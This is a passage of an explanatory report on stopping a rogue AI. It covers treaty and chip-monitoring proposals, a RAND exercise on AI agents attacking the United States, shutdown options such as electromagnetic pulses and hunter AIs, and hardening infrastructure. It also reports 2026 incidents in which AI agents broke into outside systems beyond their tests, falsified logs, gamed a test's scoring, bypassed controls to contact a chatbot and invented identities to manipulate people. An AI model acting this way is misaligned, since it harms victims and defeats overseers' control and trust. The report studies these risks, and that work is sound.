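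The chip limit would also do little against an AI that had already escaped. Eight H100s can run a model with a trillion parameters, so 16 could run two copies, and nobody would have to register the chips. The AI could also find some places to hide in registered data centres, because detecting the training of a new model is easier than telling whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. The team judged in August 2025 that the models of the time probably couldn't do much to advance superintelligence just by running. Models have improved a lot since then, so an agreement signed now might need to control what they are used for as well.

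### Finding the chips and checking their use

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. An appendix to the draft lists when governments should have found clusters of each size and how long, under the team's assumptions, each would take to reach the ban's threshold.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10^24 operations | When governments should have found it |
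|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the training times, so most clusters would be monitored before they could finish a banned run. The treaty's text is less realistic. It gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but the appendix's estimate for the smallest clusters is two years.

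Many of the tools for finding chips already exist. Satellites and electricity records work well for finding clusters of 10,000 chips but are of little use for clusters of 100. Sales records can help find smaller clusters, unless the chips were smuggled. Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can count the chips, install cameras and stay on site.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could install cables that were fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. That would work until someone found a way to train over slow connections. Operators could also declare what their chips had done, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched.

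The draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use even if a capable state tried to cheat in secret. A weaker version might take months. Engineers would then have to adapt existing chips or wait for new ones to replace them. Software updates could make some current chips report their location, but an owner could refuse the update, and a determined government could probably defeat it.

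*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also finds that many of the ideal tools aren't feasible yet, but argues that physical inspection can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, warns that researchers have proposed many methods without working out how to combine them, and that a bad combination could create new weaknesses.

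The best method available now is also the most intrusive, because it puts foreign inspectors inside data centres. To ease this trade-off between transparency and security, the draft would allow military and intelligence sites to have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but a government that planned to cheat would probably use one of those sites. Whistleblowers, who are promised asylum under the draft, might expose the cheating, as a defector eventually exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

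A state could probably hide a hundred chips, and perhaps a thousand. On the team's assumptions, a thousand chips would exceed the ban's training limit in 12 days but would need more than three years for a training run a hundred times larger. The team set the limit below the level it considers dangerous, so secret training at that scale need not be a disaster if someone discovers it in time and nobody has found much better algorithms.

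### Inspections and air strikes

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft agreement would instead require its council to approve each inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China were the council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own site.

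Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites. Even so, the inspections would be weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Baruch's fear that a great power would veto action against itself would apply to this treaty too.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft would allow "Protective Actions" against members and non-members, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, and no attacker could use the treaty as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

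A non-member wouldn't have agreed to any of this, and might treat an air strike as an act of war. The threat would be most credible against countries that couldn't hit back, and much less credible against nuclear-armed states, which include the two council members.

### An off switch, or a threat of sabotage

Earlier in 2025, the same institute's governance team made a more modest request in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The team wants governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI everywhere if governments chose to. Actually stopping it would be a "Halt", which might last decades. Governments could build the switch without agreeing now on how dangerous AI is.

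This plan deals more directly with an escaped AI, because its first stage is an emergency response. Barnett and Scher ask how the world would shut down a capable AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control, and suggest learning from computer worms. They mention identity checks on customers, proof of humanity for certain tasks, and joint exercises by cyber and military agencies. Proof of humanity could make it harder for an AI to hire people. But the document is a research agenda of about 400 questions, so it mostly identifies problems that still need to be solved.

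Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose deterrence instead of a treaty. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, they would do so because the project could undermine their security if the state kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone's security if it lost control.

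Deterrence of this kind needs much less cooperation than a treaty, but a state would have to detect and disable a dangerous project before it succeeded. Barnett and Scher point out that each project would also need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival states couldn't see inside and interfere. They also worry that two countries that had stopped fearing each other might still rush ahead for profit and build an AI that neither could control.

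In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful work is to make the threats less likely to end in war. That seems plausible, but the measures that would make deterrence stable, such as letting rivals see into each other's data centres, would themselves form much of an agreement to limit AI. Threats can also influence a government that is considering a dangerous project, but not an AI that has already escaped.

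None of the three proposals does much about robots. The draft treaty permits research on "robotics for specific tasks" and allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles. Its limits could slow the development of a general-purpose AI to control humanoids, but it would not limit how many bodies factories could build. The Off Switch concentrates on chips, security and emergency response, and sabotage would target AI projects. An AI that evaded any of these schemes would have the same machines and hired workers available as before.

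### Would rivals agree, and should they?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argues that rival powers are unlikely to accept or obey global limits on AI. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt advanced AI development. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they propose starting with less demanding steps, such as emergency hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

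That answers Thierer only if the two governments are in an assurance game, where small steps can build trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government could take all the small steps and still race when it mattered. The draft includes no way to change leaders' minds about the danger, so it is better evidence of what they could do once convinced than of whether they will be convinced.

Thierer has also warned that global control of AI could be dangerous. The draft would let governments monitor data centres, question researchers and bomb buildings. The team replies that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that did what it was told, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply is strong if superintelligence is coming soon, but if it is decades away or impossible, the world would accept new surveillance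 powers and gain little protection.

The risk of war is harder to dismiss. Barnett and Scher rate it as low under a halt and high under mutual sabotage, but these ratings are their own judgements and assume that the halt has broad international support. If two powers imposed a halt on an unwilling third, the third could see it as very similar to sabotage.

A halt could give up enormous benefits. People could still use existing models, and specialised AI could still help to discover drugs, but they would lose whatever more capable general systems might have achieved. The team accepts this loss because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. At that level, most people would probably accept slower medical progress in return for safety. But a halt would give up just as much if the true risk were one in ten thousand, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that risk.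 In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, which means most gave a lower figure.

### Signs of public support

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign. The range of signatories suggests that a halt could win support from more than one political party, but most of them would lose nothing from a halt.

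Polls in the United States also show support for limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but Gallup found something similar earlier that year, when 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Most people in Gallup's survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a politician could use it to argue for either a treaty or a race. Neither poll included people in China, whose government would have half the votes on the treaty's council.

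## A simulated attack by rogue AI agents, and what one country could do alone

Governments would need months or years to negotiate and enforce any of the draft agreements, but a government facing an AI that had already escaped might have only days, and might have to act before any other country agreed to help. In a RAND exercise about such a crisis, officials and analysts played the American president's senior security advisers during a simulated attack on the country by AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the results.

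### How the exercise worked

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and everyone else played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security.

Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior decision-makers in the US government, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had only one, along with 11 analysts.

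In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The agents were spreading through computers and machines worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

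### Attribution came first

The players cared most about identifying the attacker, because the best response to China conflicted with the best response to a rogue AI. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to quickly prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. If the attackers were terrorists, they also wanted China in a broad coalition.

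How sure would a government need to be before it treated China as the attacker? Let q be the probability that China was responsible, M the cost of mobilising against China by mistake, and C the cost of cooperating with China by mistake. Mobilising is the better choice only if

q × C > (1 − q) × M, or q > M / (M + C).

If mobilising by mistake would be three times as bad as cooperating by mistake, the government should mobilise only if it is more than 75% sure that China did it. An adviser who thought the two mistakes equally bad would recommend mobilising at anything above 50%, so two advisers could agree about the evidence and still recommend opposite policies.

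Waiting for better evidence would also give the agents time to spread. If the number of machines they controlled doubled each day, it would grow 128-fold during a week-long investigation. A capable AI would also have a reason to plant evidence against China, since a confrontation between the two countries would keep them from working together against it. Investigators have never publicly proved who wrote the Conficker worm, even though its creators weren't known to be framing anyone.

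The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. Many pointed out that most people with the skills to do this work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing.

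All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a back channel to Beijing should exist before a crisis. The US and Chinese governments later agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The players also wanted to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. These aims could easily conflict, because Beijing might interpret a show of force as preparation for war just as Washington was asking it for help. One group added that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so even a prearranged channel would need equipment that the AI couldn't reach.

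### Switching off selected machines

Every group wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control but doubted that the government could do it. The players didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first. Shutting everything down would be simpler but would also stop machines that people needed to survive the crisis.

To shut down only the dangerous machines, officials would need to know which machines were in use and where, and get help from the companies that made and operated them. Many of the robots would be imports, so some of those companies would be abroad. A foreign maker could refuse, wait for its own government's permission, or have lost control of its systems to the same AI. A software off switch might also fail in a hijacked machine, so some players wanted built-in physical switches. RAND's design rules for robots would require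 a similar safe shutdown, but they would not add one to robots already sold.

Two of the groups discussed whether such switches would threaten security and civil rights. A hostile state would value a remote switch that could stop every delivery robot in a country, and a government could use it against its own citizens. A switch that someone has to press by hand is safer in both respects but would take much longer to use on a million machines. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

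*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what a more orderly shutdown plan might include. The plan treats an AI that deliberately resists control differently from an accident, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to intervene. It divides each kind of incident into three classes of severity.

| Severity | If an AI is resisting | If the cause is accidental |
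|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, steps that need human approval |
| Class 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying it compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on compute |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

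The measures for accidents take effect quickly and are easy to reset, like a stock exchange's automatic halt in trading. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. An AI that resists would adapt to any automatic measure, so people would have to choose each step and keep it in place until they had confirmed it had worked. The targets are whatever the AI needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity.

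Shutting these down only contains the AI. Someone also has to remove it before turning everything back on, or the surviving copies, some of which may be dormant on ordinary devices, will start running again. A country acting alone could clean every computer within its borders and still be reinfected from abroad on the day it reconnected, just as smallpox returned to Yugoslavia from abroad. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential once an AI has spread across borders, and says the alternative would be to violate other countries' sovereignty.

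### How much the exercise can tell

The exercise included only Americans' choices, so it shows that American advisers would want Chinese help but not whether China would give it. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the AI was real or an American cyberweapon that had gone wrong. Between the two turns, the players also received confirmation that AI agents were responsible, which settled the hardest question. A real government might never be that certain, or might be certain but unable to convince anyone else.

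RAND ran the exercise only four times, with small changes to the scenario between runs, and did not measure whether a response would have worked. Notetakers recorded what people said, and RAND analysts then picked out the main issues. A later exercise in the same series, about an AI-designed virus, had ten runs and 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). RAND's Rich Girven says the purpose of the series is preparedness rather than prediction.

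The agreement about cooperation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every group played through a scenario in which the agents were spreading worldwide. The doubts about shutting down machines are more informative, because the scenario didn't require anyone to say that the government lacked the ability, and some of the players had worked in the agencies that would need it.

### Three emergency options for a country acting alone

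If other governments couldn't agree in time, the United States might try to stop the AI everywhere by itself. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to do this: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and a specialised AI that fights the rogue one. The paper assumes an extreme case, in which an AI is spreading worldwide and imminently threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. Vermeer chose options that could conceivably reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out quickly, without long negotiations.

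#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can create damaging voltages in electronics and power lines below. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away. The aim of using such a pulse against an AI would be to destroy the computers running it or cut off their electricity.

One explosion would affect a very large area, but the pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, which is a bit larger than Portugal. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about

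15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150.

Even that might not destroy the right equipment. Long wires pick up much more energy than short ones, so the electricity grid is vulnerable. Computers are protected by the walls of the building they are in. A building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The attack could therefore black out the surrounding cities and leave the AI's computers intact. Nobody can find out how well the attack would work without trying it.

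An AI whose computers survived the pulse would still need electricity. If it had shielded robots that could restore its power, the pulse would hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Otherwise, it would have to wait, like everyone else, for overworked human repair crews. Keeping robots scarce beforehand would therefore make any attack on the AI's power supply more effective, including attacks much less destructive than a pulse.

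The United States could launch the weapons without anyone's consent, but it would depend on other nuclear powers not to retaliate against what would look exactly like a nuclear first strike. It would also have to space out the explosions, because the atmosphere needs to recover between pulses. Russia and China would have to keep trusting an American explanation while repeated explosions destroyed their infrastructure. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to particular data centres or regions would be better when officials know where the AI is.

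#### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. The internet can't be turned off from a single place, so Vermeer considers three places to interfere with it.

The largest network companies constantly tell each other which routes lead where. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, so the US government would need foreign governments to order them to do it.

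The United States has more control over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Conficker depended on this system, which is why the registries could block it. But if the main servers were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because computers keep local copies of recent translations. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and use them directly, since names are mainly for people's convenience.

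Workers could also disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than a thousand of these buildings and over 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Disconnecting enough of them could cut off whole regions and slow the AI considerably. But Vermeer thinks this would require near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and that networks would probably reroute traffic.

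Even a successful internet shutdown wouldn't remove the AI from any computer. The shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and industry, and the people hunting for the AI would have to coordinate without the internet. An AI that had prepared for this might operate through its isolated copies more effectively than governments could with their offices cut off from each other.

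#### Fighting it with another AI

The last option is to release specialised programs onto the internet. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves into any computer they could enter and use up its processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer credits this idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. Alternatively, a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

Either tool would need to break into computers and adapt as the rogue AI did. A hunter free enough to beat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control. A built-in off switch would help people stop it after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch first. The hunter would have one advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres to run in, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could steal. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative.

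They would probably do less damage than a nuclear pulse or the loss of the internet, if they worked as intended, but they would have to enter computers in every country where the AI had spread. If a Chinese hospital's computers stopped working, its staff would have trouble telling whether the rogue AI or the American hunter was responsible. Beijing would then face the same attribution problem as the players in RAND's exercise, with the United States as the suspect. If it attacked the hunter, the two governments' defences would be fighting each other while the rogue AI kept spreading. Getting permission in advance would prevent much of this, but the United States would then no longer be acting alone.

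#### Combining the options, or bombing data centres

Vermeer suggests that a government might combine the options, starting with the defensive AI and saving the nuclear pulse for last. But the options could interfere with each other. The defensive AI couldn't reach copies of the rogue AI on computers that a shutdown had disconnected, and a pulse might destroy the data centres running the defensive AI.

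The paper leaves out air strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. They would be hard even in one large country. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher about threats to sabotage a rival's AI, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

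Vermeer's analysis is preliminary and omits local measures, such as cutting off one data centre, which may be the most useful against an AI that hasn't yet spread far. Vermeer concludes that a single country is unlikely to have a reliable solution once an AI has spread worldwide, and that governments could respond much better if they had planned together beforehand. This agrees with what the players said, but the two sources aren't independent, because Vermeer co-wrote the report on the exercise and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper.

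### Hardening instead of cooperating

A country could also make its own power stations, factories and machines harder for an AI to take over and easier to run without computers. This hardening needs no treaty, and the country that pays for it gets most of the benefit, as with the vaccine stockpiles in Barrett's work on public goods.

Gruetzemacher thinks hardening is politically easier than pausing AI or working out how to give it safe goals. Hardening includes building power stations that people can shut down by hand, and autonomous machines whose hardware refuses any command without an authorised digital signature. Governments would also protect food and medicine supplies against a long shutdown. Leaders would be more willing to cut the power if they knew that people could survive a week without electricity, and an AI planning a takeover would have to take that willingness into account.

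Others at RAND make the case on competitive grounds. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become routine, and argues that a country that handles them well could overtake one that built advanced AI first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend resilience and deterrence as an alternative to racing towards AGI or restricting it. A government that would never join a halt might accept either argument.

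Hardening is more doubtful as a defense against a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, so defenders should base their safeguards on those laws. One of their examples is the one-time pad, a code that adds a random key to a message of the same length and never uses that key again. Anyone who intercepts a 20-letter message in this code learns only its length, because every possible 20-letter message has an equally likely key that would turn it into the intercepted text. No amount of intelligence can break the code as long as the key stays secret.

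The AI could still try to get the key from a person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is unreliable, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of five people, and the attempts were independent, its chance of persuading all five would be 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. This reverses the weakest-link problem, since a single refusal would stop the AI.

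But there are many such sites to protect. If a country had 10,000 of them and the AI tried each one once, it would have about a 96% chance of getting into at least one. Thousands of people would have refused it along the way, though, and some of them would presumably have raised the alarm. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer to slow the AI down and make it easier to notice, but they don't promise a perfect defence.

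*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people have already beaten many of the safeguards that RAND relies on. The Stuxnet worm, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges even though their controllers weren't connected to the internet. The post argues that governments probably couldn't protect everything an AI might use as a weapon, from self-driving cars to the water supply, or finish the work before AI became too capable. Few leaders are worried enough to start. The post still argues for trying, because effective defences would protect against an AI regardless of who had built or released it, including one based on an open-weight model.

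The objection about existing safeguards is fair but weaker than it seems. Stuxnet shows that isolated machines can be compromised, but its makers needed years and detailed knowledge of one plant. An AI would have to do something similar at many plants, probably while people were looking for it. The objection about time is harder to answer, since owners keep power equipment and industrial machines for decades, and a country can't replace them all in a year or two.

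Hardening could also worry other countries. A country that could manage for months without the internet would have less to lose from shutting it down for everyone else. Cold War strategists had a similar concern about missile defences, which could make a country think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Governments could reduce the suspicion by sharing some of their methods, but they would again face the transparency-security trade-off, because a full account of how a power station resists attack would also help an attacker.

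Hardening also leaves the AI free to grow wherever defences are weaker. If American factories were secure, the AI could try to take over factories in a country that hadn't paid for the same protection, and eventually use what it built there against the United States. American defences might hold for a few extra months, but the United States would still need to spend those months persuading other governments to act, unless it could find and stop the AI abroad by itself.

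## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the US-China alert channel

In the summer of 2026, AI agents made by American companies broke into the computers of real organisations without the companies' permission. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about such incidents, which the players in RAND's exercise had wanted. The break-ins were far milder than anything in that exercise, but they are the best evidence so far of how soon people notice an AI acting against its developer's wishes, and whom they tell.

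### When people found out

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated, but about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These figures are from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

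| Date | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood publish reports | 46 |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Until then the agents fit the definition of a rogue AI, since OpenAI hadn't authorised the attack and didn't know its agents were responsible. But they don't seem to have been seeking independence. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored.

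Nine days is quick compared with the Conficker worm, whose creators nobody has publicly identified. But OpenAI was running the agents and could examine its own records. A government that found the same agents in its networks would have had much less evidence.

The second case took longer. An OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
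|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 |

More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Anthropic was slow too. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, which went back to April.

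Only the developers could shut these agents down, because they were running them. Hugging Face and the Australian government could close their own systems to the agents, but only once they knew something was wrong. Containment therefore needed far less cooperation than it had with Conficker, where defenders had to persuade more than a hundred registries to help. That advantage would disappear if an agent copied itself to computers its developer didn't control. Even when a developer can switch off a model, doing so doesn't undo everything the model has done. For example, malicious software that one of Anthropic's models published ran on 15 outside systems.

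Nobody has reported that any of these agents controlled a robot, a vehicle or another physical machine. But during a British security test, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times report carried by ChinaTechNews. This is closer to the danger of an AI using people than of it using robots.

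### A duty to report?

OpenAI probably had a lot of choice about when to tell Australia. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the state's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody could easily fall outside it. Any report would also go to California officials, who have no duty to protect an Australian website. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation whose data was exposed to report the breach, and it can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

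Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments could not reliably warn each other until both had rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. In September OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety rules.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking ability.

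Incidents continued after these pauses. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite controls meant to prevent it. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause on all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools (software that lets a model act). Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while AP linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for October that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

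A pause is better evidence of restraint than a signed declaration, because a company that pauses loses time while its rivals keep working. But all these pauses were voluntary. Each company decided what to pause and when to restart, and no government could have penalised it for restarting early.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, followed by coordination among companies and then among countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Restraint should spread this way in an assurance game, but these were only two companies. Three days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety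 and security concerns.

Embedded evaluators might have spotted the Australian break-in sooner, but they would have helped Australia only if their contract let them warn a victim or they could persuade OpenAI to do so. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

### From Woodside to Washington

American and Chinese leaders had discussed an AI emergency line before these break-ins. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and the Los Angeles Times calls the meeting the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about creating an emergency channel.

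American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the talks "constructive", according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). But four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The Soviet Union had been similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan.

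The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing seemed to treat the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise relations, as it had earlier climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side and focused on managing the technology's risks. A meeting that produced no safety measures could therefore disappoint Washington while giving Beijing some of what it wanted.

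That August, China's account of a meeting between Sullivan and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, indicated that a second round of talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, since leaders have little reason to let software decide when to start a nuclear war. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says they didn't seem particularly interested.

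About 18 months later, a new American model changed the administration's attitude. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

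Suspicion remained on both sides. In July, Asia Times (2026) described Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and who expected it to tighten its controls anyway. The Los Angeles Times suggested that Beijing might emphasise how far behind it was to win concessions, as it had in earlier negotiations. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that China was as uninterested in AGI as it claimed. But if Chinese leaders aren't racing towards AGI, they can fairly ask why they should make concessions to contain a danger that American companies are creating.

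### The September agreement in two versions

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before their talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said AI development should always be under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

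Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list of results, which says the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. A channel for "super intelligence incidents" could seem to exclude a fairly simple program that shut down a power station, so the officials running the channel would need to agree on what the name covers.

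The governments also disagree about who else should help set the rules. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump later told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation".

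On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave the most detailed American account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned against "illusions" about their differences. Yeni Şafak reports that he had earlier suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents, the only one of these topics that deals directly with a rogue AI.

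### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

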